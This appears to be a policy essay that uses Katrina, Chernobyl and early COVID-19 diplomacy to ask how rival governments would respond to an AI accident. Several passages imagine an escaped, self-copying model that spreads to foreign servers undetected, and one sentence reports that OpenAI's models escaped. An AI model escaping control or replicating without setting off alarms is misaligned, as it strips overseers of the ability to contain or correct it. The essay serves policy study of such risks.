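Help also requires a government willing to accept it. Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. *Donor countries as aid recipients* (Bookmiller and Bookmiller, 2016) counts offers from 151 countries and international organisations. The United States accepted help from 108 of them within a month.

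Adversaries of the United States made large offers of aid. According to The New York Sun's *U.S. Rejects Cuban Aid, 20 Million Barrels of Iranian Oil*, Cuba offered to send medical staff, and Venezuela offered 50 tons of food, 20 tons of bottled water and 120 first aid workers. Iran offered 20 million barrels of oil if the United States lifted sanctions.

The Michigan Daily reported that officials turned down the oil because of that condition. Iran had also offered relief supplies to the American Red Cross, with no conditions mentioned, and Iranian newspapers reported that nobody had replied. Voice of America quoted a State Department spokesman as saying that decisions depended only on need. The spokesman indicated that Cuban medics wouldn't be needed because so many American medics had volunteered. The spokesman also said that Venezuela was giving money through Citgo, the American subsidiary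 of its state oil company, so the United States didn't reject all help from rivals.

After Hurricane Katrina, Washington declined help from allies as well as rivals, including 54 of 77 recorded offers (70%) from Canada, Britain and Israel. Much of the trouble was administrative, because the government had few procedures for receiving foreign aid. Inspectors recalled British ready meals over fears of mad cow disease, and Italian medical supplies went unused because they had no English labels. Katrina therefore shows that a rich state may turn down a rival's help, but it is weak evidence that rivalry was the main reason.

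Pride probably played a part as well. Bookmiller and Bookmiller note that governments of every kind want to look in charge, and that a worse disaster can make them more reluctant to accept help because more of the world is watching. Rivals know this, and some of the offers of help after Katrina were propaganda meant to embarrass the United States. Chinese officials might offer to send engineers to a stricken American AI company because they sincerely wanted to help, or because they expected a refusal that they could publicise.

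Foreign help worked best where officials had made arrangements beforehand. A Canadian liaison officer was already working at the Department of Homeland Security when Hurricane Katrina hit, and a rescue team from Vancouver saved 119 people in one Louisiana parish before the first American teams arrived. Afterwards the United States wrote procedures for receiving foreign aid. It has since accepted small gifts from rivals, including $100,000 from China after a hurricane in 2008 and more than 15,000 blankets from Russia after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

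Money and blankets are easy to accept because they don't give foreigners access to anything sensitive. The American procedures recommend requesting foreign personnel only "as a last resort" unless an agreement already covers them. After an AI accident, a list of infected servers would be about as easy to accept as blankets. A visiting team of Chinese specialists would be much harder to accept, even if they were best able to help.

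### How far does this carry over to AI accidents?

The finding that rivals don't launch opportunistic attacks after natural disasters should apply fairly well to AI accidents between nuclear powers, except perhaps after an accident that spread through military networks. The evidence on aid is harder to apply, because AI accidents differ from earthquakes in whether they can spread, who is to blame and what there is to steal.

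An earthquake in Izmit couldn't spread to Athens, so Greek rescuers did nothing for Greece's own safety by going. A self-copying AI system would add the onlooker's own exposure to any goodwill, which should push it towards cooperation and away from spying. (Chernobyl's fallout and COVID-19 also crossed borders, which makes them closer comparisons in this respect.)

This applies only if the rival believes the AI system can reach it. If the accident stays inside one company's data centre, the rival probably has less reason to help than it would after an earthquake, because there are no victims to rescue.

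Blame should make a rival less willing to help after an AI accident than after an earthquake, because a company builds the AI system and a government decides how closely to supervise it. The rival would find it easier to justify mockery, bans and demands for compensation, and its public would feel less sympathy. Hurricane Katrina was partly a human failure, since the levees failed and foreign media described the government's response as paralysed. Many offers of help still came, so blame may make help more grudging without preventing it.

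Blame also makes it more humiliating to ask for help. *No relief* (Grossman, 2024) argues that leaders worry about looking incompetent to powerful donors, and that appealing for aid after a slow disaster such as a drought makes them look incompetent because it exposes the state's own failure. The paper is about countries that depend on aid, and neither the United States nor China does. But an AI accident would look even more preventable than a drought, and the audience would include a rival's customers and generals.

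Secret technology is probably the biggest obstacle. The rubble in Athens held nothing that Turkey's armed forces wanted, but an escaped model would be worth stealing. That gives the onlooker a reason to spy and the state of origin a reason to keep out foreign experts, even honest ones. The easiest help to accept would be work the onlooker did on its own territory, although the state of origin would still have to trust the onlooker not to keep a copy of the model.

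## How did Western governments respond to Chernobyl?

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The disaster was a human failure that endangered other countries. Within days the United States and its allies had offered help, criticised Soviet secrecy and begun planning what intelligence to collect. Five months after the explosion, governments from both blocs adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents.

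### How other countries found out

Declassified cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *Nuclear Accident* (1986) describe the Swedish discovery almost hour by hour. Automatic stations in Sweden recorded high radiation on Sunday 27 April, but nobody read the data until staff returned to work on Monday morning. At about the same time, workers changing shifts at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, also found high readings. Swedish officials first suspected a leak at Forsmark, so they sent most of the staff away and searched for four hours before declaring the plant safe.

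By then similar readings had come in from all over Sweden and from Finland, and Swedish measurements pointed to a reactor accident rather than a nuclear test. Swedish diplomats asked their contacts in Moscow about it that afternoon, but the contacts said they had no information. At a press conference, the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, avoided saying where the accident was, although Swedish officials were already certain it was in the Soviet Union. She then telephoned Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to ask for help locating it.

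Soviet television announced the accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion. The announcement is four sentences long in the English text in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*. It says that an accident has damaged a reactor, that the injured are getting help and that the government has set up a commission. It doesn't mention radiation or give the date of the accident.

The Soviet Union kept the accident secret from its allies as well as its rivals. Radioactive material had drifted over Poland, a Soviet ally, but Poles learned of the accident from Western radio. American intelligence agencies had also missed it. One of their papers from 29 April calls this disturbing because the accident had unfolded for three days in a region that NATO watched for signs of war.

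### The help that Moscow refused and the help it took

By the middle of 29 April, Soviet diplomats in Stockholm had asked Sweden's nuclear inspectors how to put out a reactor fire. The diplomat who made contact could give no details, so the Swedes had to guess that the reactor's graphite was burning. They knew little about such fires, but suggested cooling the reactor with water and sealing in the core. They also recommended asking the British, who had fought a graphite fire at Windscale in the 1950s. The Swedes were willing to help, but because they didn't know what had happened, their advice may have been dangerous. The CIA worried the same day that water might set off another nuclear reaction.

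The BBC reported that the Soviets had also approached the West Germans in Bonn, and the CIA noted that Bonn had offered to help.

The United States also offered help that Tuesday, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Humanitarian, Technical Aid to Soviets* reported. Rozanne Ridgway, an assistant secretary of state, gave a Soviet diplomat a message from President Ronald Reagan to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States could immediately send scientists from its Nuclear Emergency Search Team. It could also provide forecasts of where the fallout would drift, a helicopter-borne system for mapping it, and doctors with experience of radiation exposure. The State Department wanted more information about the accident, but it didn't make help conditional on Soviet openness and told its diplomats to raise the request separately from the president's message.

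A second folder with the same title, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), contains the Soviet response to the American government's offer of assistance. On 30 April a Soviet official delivered a note thanking Reagan and saying that the Soviet Union didn't need assistance at present. Secretary of State George Shultz told an American television interviewer that he wouldn't call this a refusal, but the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American news programme, reported that Moscow had turned the offer down.

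The Soviets did accept help from Robert Gale, who ran a bone marrow transplant unit at the University of California, Los Angeles. Radiation can destroy bone marrow, and a transplant may save the patient. Armand Hammer, an American oil executive with old Soviet connections, had offered Gale's services in a letter to Gorbachev dated 29 April. The Soviets agreed by 1 May, and Gale was due in Moscow the next evening. The State Department warned the embassy in a cable that Gale did not want to look "sponsored" by the American government and might contact the embassy quietly. The White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, mentioned the trip in a briefing anyway.

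Moscow also bought equipment, materials and medicines from foreign companies. It was apparently willing to take help that it could present as private or commercial. The type of help may also have mattered, since Gale would be treating patients, while the official offer included government scientists and an aerial survey system. After an AI accident, a state might likewise find it easier to accept a respected foreign engineer or a commercial security firm than a rival government's team.

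### How American officials used the accident

The Soviet government had reason to be wary of American specialists. In an intelligence paper of 29 April, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union and others planned to gather information from any Western organisation that helped to fight the fire, clean up or treat the injured. They also proposed studying how Soviet civil defence performed in the nearest thing to a nuclear war, and suggested that concern for American travellers might even justify openly monitoring radiation inside the Soviet Union.

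Some of this information would have been useful to everyone, since the paper also dealt with what the accident could teach about reactor safety. The paper also does not show that Reagan made his offer in order to spy. But specialists who can help with an accident will usually learn things that their intelligence services want to know, whatever their reasons for going. That would be at least as true of engineers inside an AI company that had suffered an accident.

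Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, combined sympathy and propaganda in a single memo. He enclosed a draft letter offering condolences and help, and recommended releasing it to the press once diplomats had delivered it. He also wanted officials to brief reporters on the extra danger that Soviet secrecy had caused, and to link this to the administration's case for exchanges with the Soviet Union.

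Whether or not anyone took Feith's advice, Reagan soon made a similar argument. *Ronald Reagan ripped the Soviet cover-up of Chernobyl*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes his private complaint that the Russians, as usual, would not put out any facts. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on the President's Trip to Indonesia* (1986) on 4 May, Reagan repeated the offer of help, but he also contrasted the openness of free nations with Soviet secrecy and said the Soviets owed the world an explanation. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher had criticised the lack of information the day before, in a speech catalogued as *Margaret Thatcher on handling of Chernobyl* (1986).

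The link to arms control was less direct. The intelligence paper predicted that Moscow's failure to warn other countries would make Soviet diplomats less persuasive in every negotiation, from arms control to trade. In public, Shultz used the accident mainly to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and added that Washington was still waiting for a Soviet response to its proposals. *Dealing with disaster*, a commentary on the American response, accuses the administration of immediately treating Chernobyl as an opportunity. The charge seems fair for propaganda and intelligence planning, but the released papers from 29 April don't propose any military move.

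None of this is likely to have made the fire harder to put out. Moscow had refused American help four days before Reagan's speech, so the speech did not cause the refusal. In the payoff model, these were gains that did little to hinder containment. The intelligence plans might have done more damage if Moscow had let the Americans in and then caught them spying.

### What the press did, and what governments did to protect themselves

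The inflated death tolls came mostly from the press. On 29 April the American news agency UPI reported that more than 2,000 people had died, citing a Kiev resident who had "checked hospitals." Soviet television reported two deaths. The American embassy in Moscow passed on UPI's figures but noted that it could not evaluate them. By 14 May the official Soviet count was nine. More people died later, but the early deaths never came close to 2,000.

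Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, also thought the West had exaggerated the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Film Shows Sakharov Discussing Chernobyl*. His opinion carries some weight because he opposed the Soviet government, but he was in internal exile and probably had limited information.

American officials sometimes played down the rumours. When reporters asked whether the core of a second Chernobyl reactor was melting, the State Department's prepared answer was that it had no indication of this. Shultz did say the accident looked much larger than Soviet reports suggested, but he was right.

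The press and government weren't entirely separate, though. Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster, carried stories that Kiev's buses had been taken out of regular service to evacuate people and that the city's water supply was contaminated. The embassy viewed both stories with "a great deal of suspicion." Because the American government funded the broadcaster, it bore some responsibility for the errors, even if no official ordered them.

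Governments also took steps to protect their own people. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Nuclear Reactor Accident* (Speakes, 1986) announced a task force of American agencies led by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The United States sent radiation-monitoring teams to several European countries, warned Americans against visiting the Kiev area and advised them to avoid Eastern European milk. The European Community suspended some food imports from Eastern Europe, then replaced the ban with limits on contamination.

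The ban on Eastern European food imports hurt farmers there, and Western farmers may have welcomed it. But Western governments later replaced it with a test that safe food could pass, which suggests they mainly wanted to protect public health. A similar policy for AI would let a foreign company's products back in once they met a published safety standard.

### Gorbachev's reply

Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In a later explanation published by the Gorbachev Foundation, he said he had wanted a more precise analysis before addressing the country, and admitted that the leadership had been afraid of causing panic.

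In his televised address, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*, Gorbachev (1986) said that two people had died in the accident itself and that 299 had gone to hospital with radiation sickness, seven of whom had since died. He thanked Gale and another American doctor, along with the foreign firms that had sold supplies. He also praised the IAEA for its objectivity.

Gorbachev then accused governments, politicians and the media in some NATO countries, especially the United States, of an unrestrained anti-Soviet campaign. He cited as examples stories of thousands of victims, mass graves and a deserted Kiev. He said the campaign's organisers wanted to discredit the Soviet Union and distract people from its proposals to end nuclear testing. He called complaints about a lack of information contrived, and said his government had informed its citizens and foreign governments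 as soon as it had reliable facts.

Gorbachev's criticism of the press was partly justified, but his defence of Soviet disclosure doesn't fit the American and Swedish accounts. The State Department said on 29 April that it had learned of the accident from the Soviet news agency and that Moscow had not contacted it through diplomatic channels. Gorbachev also used the accident politically. In the same address, he extended the Soviet pause in nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and suggested meeting Reagan there to agree a test ban.

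The White House replied to Gorbachev's address the same day. In *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev's Address* (1986), Speakes denied that the United States had tried to use the tragedy for political gain and blamed Soviet secrecy for any inaccurate reports. Feith's memo makes the denial hard to accept in full. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017) summarises a cable in which British diplomats in Moscow found little new information in the address and no real hint of an apology.

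But Gorbachev also used the address to propose a system under the IAEA for prompt warning of nuclear accidents, arrangements for countries to help one another, and a special conference in Vienna. Although the two leaders were trading insults, Speakes said within a day that these ideas deserved "the most serious consideration."

### The conventions on notification and assistance

The leaders of the seven major industrial democracies had asked for something very similar nine days earlier. Their *Tokyo Economic Summit Conference Statement on the Soviet Nuclear Reactor Accident* (American Presidency Project, 1986) criticises the Soviet failure to provide information but offers medical and technical help. It calls for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay." At the end of May, Gorbachev sent Thatcher a message urging governments to start work on an international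 safety regime without delay (*Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee*, 1986).

Governments could build on existing IAEA work. The agency already had guidelines on reporting accidents and had been writing reactor safety standards since 1974. The Soviet Union had helped to manage the work on the standards and had formally approved them, though according to the State Department it had been less careful than others about following guidelines such as those on notifying neighbouring countries. Experts from both blocs drafted the conventions in Vienna over the summer, and an IAEA conference adopted them on 26 September. This fits Kelman's view that disasters speed up diplomacy that already has some basis.

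The notification convention applies when an accident at a reactor or other listed nuclear facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) sets out what the state responsible must then do:

- It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where.
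- It must promptly give them whatever information it has that could help them limit the harm, including the suspected cause, the make-up of the release, weather data and radiation measurements.
- It must keep that information up to date and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries.
- It must name a point of contact for warnings, which has to be available at all times.

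The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents needed only three states to agree to be bound by it. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so immediately, and it came into force on 27 October. China signed on the first day it was open for signature. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

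The biggest gap in the Early Notification Convention is that the state where the accident happens decides whether a release is likely to matter abroad. Foreign inspectors have no right to check, and the convention requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. Reporting is voluntary for accidents outside the listed activities, which don't include nuclear weapons. A state need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, so the duty might not cover another explosion like the one the Soviets concealed at Kyshtym in 1957. The convention has no penalties, and states can opt out of its procedures for binding settlement of disputes.

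The convention on assistance is weaker still, because it mostly organises help that governments want to give and receive. A state may ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, wherever the accident began. The state it asks must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. The convention also covers who directs foreign teams, who pays and what legal protection the helpers have. No state has to request, accept or provide help. Had the convention been in force at the time, the Soviet Union could still have turned down Reagan's offer without breaching it.

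Had the notification convention been in force in April 1986, it would have put more pressure on Moscow. Once Soviet officials knew that fallout might reach other countries, staying silent would have broken a clear rule. But they could have claimed not to know yet, and leaders may in fact not know if their subordinates hide bad news from them.

### Why the two sides cooperated, and what carries over to AI

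Western governments did little to contain the accident. They cooperated with the Soviet Union mainly on preparing for future accidents, and their limited exposure may help to explain this. Radiation in Sweden averaged two to three times the normal level, rising to 10 to 15 times in places with heavy rain, and officials told the public that no special precautions were necessary. The United States was farther away. But since a reactor in Ukraine could contaminate Sweden, many countries could expect to need warning of a foreign accident one day.

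A rival's exposure to an AI accident could be much higher than the West's exposure to Chernobyl or close to zero, depending on how far the system spread. The facts would also be harder to establish from abroad, since network traffic reveals less about its source than fallout does. After Chernobyl, Sweden could infer from airborne particles that a reactor core was seriously damaged, and its weather service used wind data to estimate that the accident could have happened early on Saturday.

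Western countries' own reactors also influenced their response. Gorbachev said the world had more than 370 reactors, 40 of them Soviet. The CIA expected the accident to hurt Western Europe's nuclear industry, and a Finnish energy official told the American embassy that it would make a fifth Finnish reactor harder to build. The leaders at the Tokyo summit insisted that properly managed nuclear power would keep growing. A convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents let them reassure voters while criticising Moscow's secrecy, and it would also protect their countries if a neighbour's reactor failed.

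This reason partly applies to AI, since either the United States or China could be the next to need a warning, and a disaster in one country could turn the public against AI in both. But the West wasn't racing the Soviet Union to build the best civilian reactor, and describing a radioactive cloud reveals few secrets. An account of how an AI system escaped could reveal many more, which is a problem for any proposal to copy the nuclear convention.

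Gorbachev's wish for openness is the hardest of these reasons to assess. He had been calling for more publicity and candour for about a year, and the CIA saw the accident as a critical test of this, which he failed at first. According to *Political Fallout* (2017), Soviet civil defence officials pressed for prompt warnings, but the Communist Party and the KGB feared the consequences of the accident.

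The disaster seems to have made Gorbachev more impatient with secrecy. At a Politburo meeting on 3 July, according to notes from the National Security Archive (1986), he told scientists and ministers that they had assured the leadership for 30 years that everything was safe, and that millions of people at home and abroad were demanding an answer. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986) records his complaint that neither civil defence nor the medical services had been ready. Gorbachev also wanted arms agreements with the West, which gave him another reason to look trustworthy.

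AI doesn't give leaders those motives. The United States and China did agree on an incident channel two months after OpenAI's models escaped, but that accident did far less damage than Chernobyl, and neither country's leader had to explain deaths to his public.

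## How did governments respond to China's outbreak in early 2020?

In January 2020 COVID-19 looked to most of the world like a Chinese problem, and by April it was a problem almost everywhere. If a rival cooperates more as its own exposure grows, relations between the United States and China should have improved over those months. Instead they got worse. American officials offered experts and masks while they thought the danger at home was low, then spent March and April arguing with China about who was to blame. (Where the virus came from remains an open question, but neither government waited for an answer before making accusations.)

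### The offer of American experts

Hospitals in Wuhan identified unexplained cases of pneumonia in late December 2019. On 3 January the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. Three days later Redfield and the American health secretary, Alex Azar, offered to send specialists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

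For weeks, China neither accepted nor refused the offer. Azar repeated it on 27 January and again at a press conference the next day. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that he learned there that China had agreed to admit a team led by the World Health Organization (WHO). China then took nearly two weeks to approve the team's membership, according to The Japan Times (2020).

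On 13 February Larry Kudlow, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, complained that China still hadn't invited the Americans in. He said that President Xi Jinping had assured President Donald Trump that China would accept American help, but "they won't let us". Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, replied that China was cooperating, according to Channels Television's *WHO Defends China After US Criticism Over Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020). The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese spokesman said American experts were welcome to join the WHO mission.

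The report of the WHO-China Joint Mission (WHO, 2020) describes a team of 25 experts from the WHO and eight countries, including the United States, Japan and Russia. The team started work on 16 February, nearly six weeks after the first American offer of help and more than three weeks after China sealed off Wuhan.

Pride and secrecy probably contributed to the delay. John Sitilides, a Washington strategist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, thought Chinese officials feared foreigners would discover what they had concealed and wanted China to look self-reliant. This was an outsider's guess, but the Americans did want information as well as a chance to help. Azar hoped the visitors could help establish the incubation period, the severity of the disease and the risk from people without symptoms, which the United States needed to know to protect itself.

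The WHO mission let China admit American experts without accepting help directly from the American government, much as Moscow had accepted a private American doctor after Chernobyl. AI has no organisation of comparable standing that could assemble such a team. Direct contact between governments might not be enough either. American and Chinese health officials had worked together for decades, and the CDC had staff permanently stationed in Beijing, as Azar pointed out in another South China Morning Post report. The two agencies' directors spoke within days of the first cases becoming public, but it still took six weeks for American specialists to start work.

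### Travel restrictions, masks and a remark about jobs

On 30 January, the day the WHO declared an international emergency, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told Fox Business that the outbreak would "help to accelerate the return of jobs to North America." Axios' *Wilbur Ross* (2020) reported 170 deaths and more than 7,700 infections in China at that point. Ross had first expressed sympathy for the victims and said he didn't want to talk about a victory lap. His remark about commercial gain came from a cabinet member, but it wasn't a policy. His reasoning also works only if the outbreak closes other countries' factories.

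The next day the United States barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, effective 2 February. It also quarantined Americans returning from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. According to a White House transcript, the officials who announced this also expressed sympathy, praised China's cooperation and offered technical help and supplies.

The American entry ban on Chinese travellers is weak evidence of rivalry, since a friendly government might well have done the same. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, complained that the United States had been the first country to impose such a ban and to withdraw its consulate staff from Wuhan. But Singapore, Australia and Indonesia brought in similar restrictions, and all three American airlines that flew to China had announced before the government acted that they would stop. The ban also had a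 medical reason. Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease scientist, said that a woman without symptoms had infected a colleague in Germany, and that a person could test negative one day and positive later. Airport screening would therefore miss infected people.

On 7 February, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo (2020) reported in *The United States Announces Assistance to Combat the Novel Coronavirus* that his department had helped transport nearly 17.8 tons of masks, gowns, respirators and other supplies to China, and that the United States was prepared to spend up to $100 million on the outbreak. The aid was a little less generous than it sounded, because American companies and nonprofits had donated the supplies, HuffPost reported, and the $100 million was an upper limit for China and other affected countries combined.

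Seven weeks later, American hospitals were desperately short of the same equipment. Masks do the most good where the virus is spreading fastest, which in early February was Hubei, so the shortage doesn't prove the shipment was a mistake. But officials probably wouldn't have promoted the shipment so proudly if they had expected to need the masks by the end of March. Helping China seemed to carry little risk because the danger at home seemed small.

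### Why Japan won China's thanks

The government of Japan, another rival of China, sent Wuhan 4,800 safety goggles and 5,200 isolation suits in early February, according to ReliefWeb's *Novel Coronavirus infection* (2020). The two countries dispute the Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu in Chinese), and 85% of Japanese people had an unfavourable view of China in a 2019 Pew survey. The Japanese retailer Ito-Yokado donated more than a million masks, and one Japanese association decorated its boxes with a line of old poetry about distant lands sharing one sky. Li and McElveen's *Mask diplomacy* records that China later gave Japan testing kits after an outbreak on a cruise ship docked there.

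Hua said on 4 February that Japan's support had "deeply touched" her. She had criticised Washington the day before, and now hoped the assistance Americans kept offering would "materialise at an early date". American supplies did arrive that week, so the size of the gifts doesn't explain the difference in tone. Hua particularly praised Japanese health officials for blaming the virus rather than people, whereas the most quotable American comment of the previous week had been about jobs.

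The politics were also easier because relations between China and Japan had begun to improve before the outbreak, as those between Greece and Turkey had before the 1999 earthquakes. Xi planned to visit Japan that spring, and Li and McElveen argue that the American trade war had given China a strong reason to improve relations with Tokyo. Jiji Press' *Chinese Media Hail Japan's Coronavirus Relief, with Some Political Motives* (2020) linked the admiring coverage in Chinese state media to the leadership's friendly policy towards Japan.

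Japan gave China aid but kept pressing its own complaints. In a half-hour meeting with his Chinese counterpart on 15 February, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi accepted thanks for the aid, then raised complaints about the waters around the Senkakus and China's restrictions on Japanese food, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-China Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2020).

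Japan's desire for good relations with China may have delayed its border restrictions. On 5 March the two governments postponed Xi's visit, and within hours Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced two weeks of quarantine for arrivals from China and South Korea, according to the American Journal of Transportation. The Japan Times (2020) reported that critics suspected Abe had held back to protect the visit. The timing fits that suspicion, though it could also reflect how quickly the epidemic was growing. After an AI accident, a government that wants good relations with the country where it began could delay in the same way, for example by leaving a suspect Chinese service connected to its hospitals because a summit is three weeks away.

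In April Japan set aside $2.2 billion to help manufacturers move production out of China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan to pay firms to leave China, relocate production elsewhere*. Abe's government was funding the kind of move Ross had talked about. It had a defensive reason, since the outbreak had interrupted supplies to Japanese factories. But the case also supports the idea that a state can pursue commercial gains and still help, because Japan had already sent the protective suits and didn't gloat when it made its economic move.

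### The turn to blame

Trump was slower than his officials to criticise China. On 7 February, after speaking to Xi, he tweeted that China would succeed, especially as the weather warmed up (quoted in RealClearPolicy's *US Sent Medical Supplies to China Despite Impending Threat*, 2020). In mid-March he was still praising Beijing for sharing data.

By then the two foreign ministries were trading insults. Pompeo was calling the disease the "Wuhan virus", although the WHO had given it a neutral name on 11 February, and Chinese officials called his term "despicable". On 12 March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, tweeted without evidence that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. He also demanded that the United States be transparent and publish its data (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). The State Department summoned the Chinese ambassador the next day. Trump later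 said that he had started naming the virus after China because of the accusation against American soldiers.

The quarrel also made it harder for the United States to work with its allies. On 25 March the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the State Department wanted it to include the words "Wuhan virus". CNN's *US push to include 'Wuhan virus' language in G7 joint statement* (2020) quotes a European diplomat who called this "a red line". According to Good Morning America's *Pompeo pushes 'Wuhan virus' label to counter Chinese disinformation*, Trump had by then said he no longer needed to use the phrase "Chinese virus", but Pompeo still insisted on "Wuhan virus".

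In February the US State Department classed five Chinese state media companies as foreign missions, and it then limited their Chinese staff in the United States to 100. On 17 March China announced that it would expel Americans working for The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. The Los Angeles Times' *China to expel 13 U.S. journalists, an unprecedented number, correspondent group says* (2020) reported that China's foreign ministry also barred them from working in Hong Kong and Macao. China presented the expulsions as a reprisal for the media restrictions, so the virus was at most part of the cause. But the expulsions removed experienced reporters from the country when foreigners badly needed independent information about the outbreak.

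China also competed for influence by sending masks and ventilators to struggling countries, and in May Xi promised that a Chinese vaccine would be a "global public good". The United States planned to vaccinate Americans first. In July the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he had pleaded with Xi for early access to a vaccine, and in the same speech he promised not to challenge China in the South China Sea. China's foreign minister granted the request days later. The timing makes it look like a bargain, but the vaccines also protected people. After an American AI accident, a rival government could seek influence by giving third countries free tools for finding copies of the system, which would help containment whatever the motive.

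### The secret American campaign against Chinese vaccines

The US military responded to China's growing influence by secretly trying to discredit Chinese vaccines. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (TimesLIVE, 2024), a Reuters investigation, reported that soldiers and contractors in Florida used fake social media accounts, at least 300 of them posing as Filipinos, to tell people not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or Sinovac's vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts played on fears that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. A senior Pentagon official admitted that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world.

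The campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021, while COVID-19 was killing Americans, so its organisers can't have thought of the disease as a Chinese problem. Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, told Reuters that it should have been in America's interest to vaccinate as many people as possible. An officer who worked on the programme said they hadn't considered public health and "were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

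This resembles the spy agency's position in the payoff model, where the agency takes the credit for an operation but bears only a fraction of the damage. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, but a secret 2019 order let military commanders overrule them. When Facebook executives complained in the summer of 2020, the military promised to stop but carried on. Some deceptive posts continued into the summer of 2021, after the Biden White House had banned the messages that spring. A president who wanted to treat a rival's AI accident as a shared emergency could have similar trouble finding and stopping every agency with a different plan.

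Nobody knows how much harm the posts did. Reuters could not establish how many people saw them or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier and China's behaviour at sea had already made many Filipinos wary.

Propaganda against a remedy can harm containment, although the worked example treated propaganda as harmless. Suppose a Chinese company releases a free program that detects copies of an escaped model, and an American agency spreads rumours in Southeast Asia that the program is spyware. Some hospitals would refuse to install it, and copies of the model would survive on their machines. The rumour would be fairly easy to believe, because a rival's security software sometimes is spyware.

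### Did leaders think the harm would stay in China?

American officials talked as if the outbreak were mainly China's problem. Redfield opened the 31 January briefing by saying that the situation in China was serious and that the current risk to Americans was low. In late February Kudlow still described the outbreak as "mostly centered in China", according to Talking Points Memo's *Kudlow Mischaracterized WHO Director While Comforting Investors About Coronavirus*. But "low risk" may only have meant that few Americans had caught the virus so far, and Fauci spent much of the January briefing on what he didn't know. Officials also have reasons to sound calm in public, so these statements are imperfect evidence of what they believed.

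Underestimation of the danger explains the response in January and February fairly well, including Ross's remark and the decision to promote a shipment of masks that Americans would soon need. It doesn't explain March, when the danger at home was obvious and relations deteriorated fastest.

American help may have been less useful by then. In early January, foreign specialists might have helped to contain an outbreak centred on one city, but by late March no team in Wuhan could have kept the virus out of New York. In the model's terms, the loss from failure (L) had become enormous, while American help could add less to the chance of containment (h). The sacrifice (c) had also grown, because any mask sent abroad was one fewer for an American nurse. The two countries could still have gained a lot by working together on vaccines and supplies, but the Americans recognised their exposure after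 the best time to help had passed. This makes COVID-19 a weaker counterexample to the idea that exposure promotes cooperation.

An AI accident could follow the same course within days. Suppose a Chinese system escapes and the only known copies are on servers in Shenzhen. American officials could truthfully say that the risk at home is low, and they might keep their specialists in reserve until a copy turned up in Ohio. By then there could be copies in 30 countries, and the specialists would be busy helping American hospitals. Lending some of them to China early, while they have less to do at home, would be safer.

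The state of origin can make this more likely by releasing evidence of how the system spreads, even before it knows how far the system has spread. The German case mattered to Fauci because it showed that a person could pass on the virus before anyone would think to test them. Foreign governments would learn something similar from a documented case of an AI system copying itself without setting off an alarm, and that would probably persuade them more than general assurances or warnings.

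### Blame as domestic politics

Blaming China was useful to American politicians. *'Don't defend Trump'* (Isenstadt, 2020) reports that in April the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns sent candidates a 57-page memo on how to talk about the pandemic. If anyone asked whether the spread of the virus was Trump's fault, candidates were to change the subject to China: "Don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban — attack China." Trump's advisers said polls showed such attacks would work, according to Daily Pakistan's *Leaked memo says Republican senators being urged to attack China over coronavirus*, although his campaign was furious about the advice not to defend him.

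The memo came more than a month after Pompeo and Zhao began their quarrel, so it isn't evidence of why the quarrel started. But the general timing is consistent with Trump needing to shift responsibility, since he praised Xi while the American outbreak was small and turned on China as it grew.

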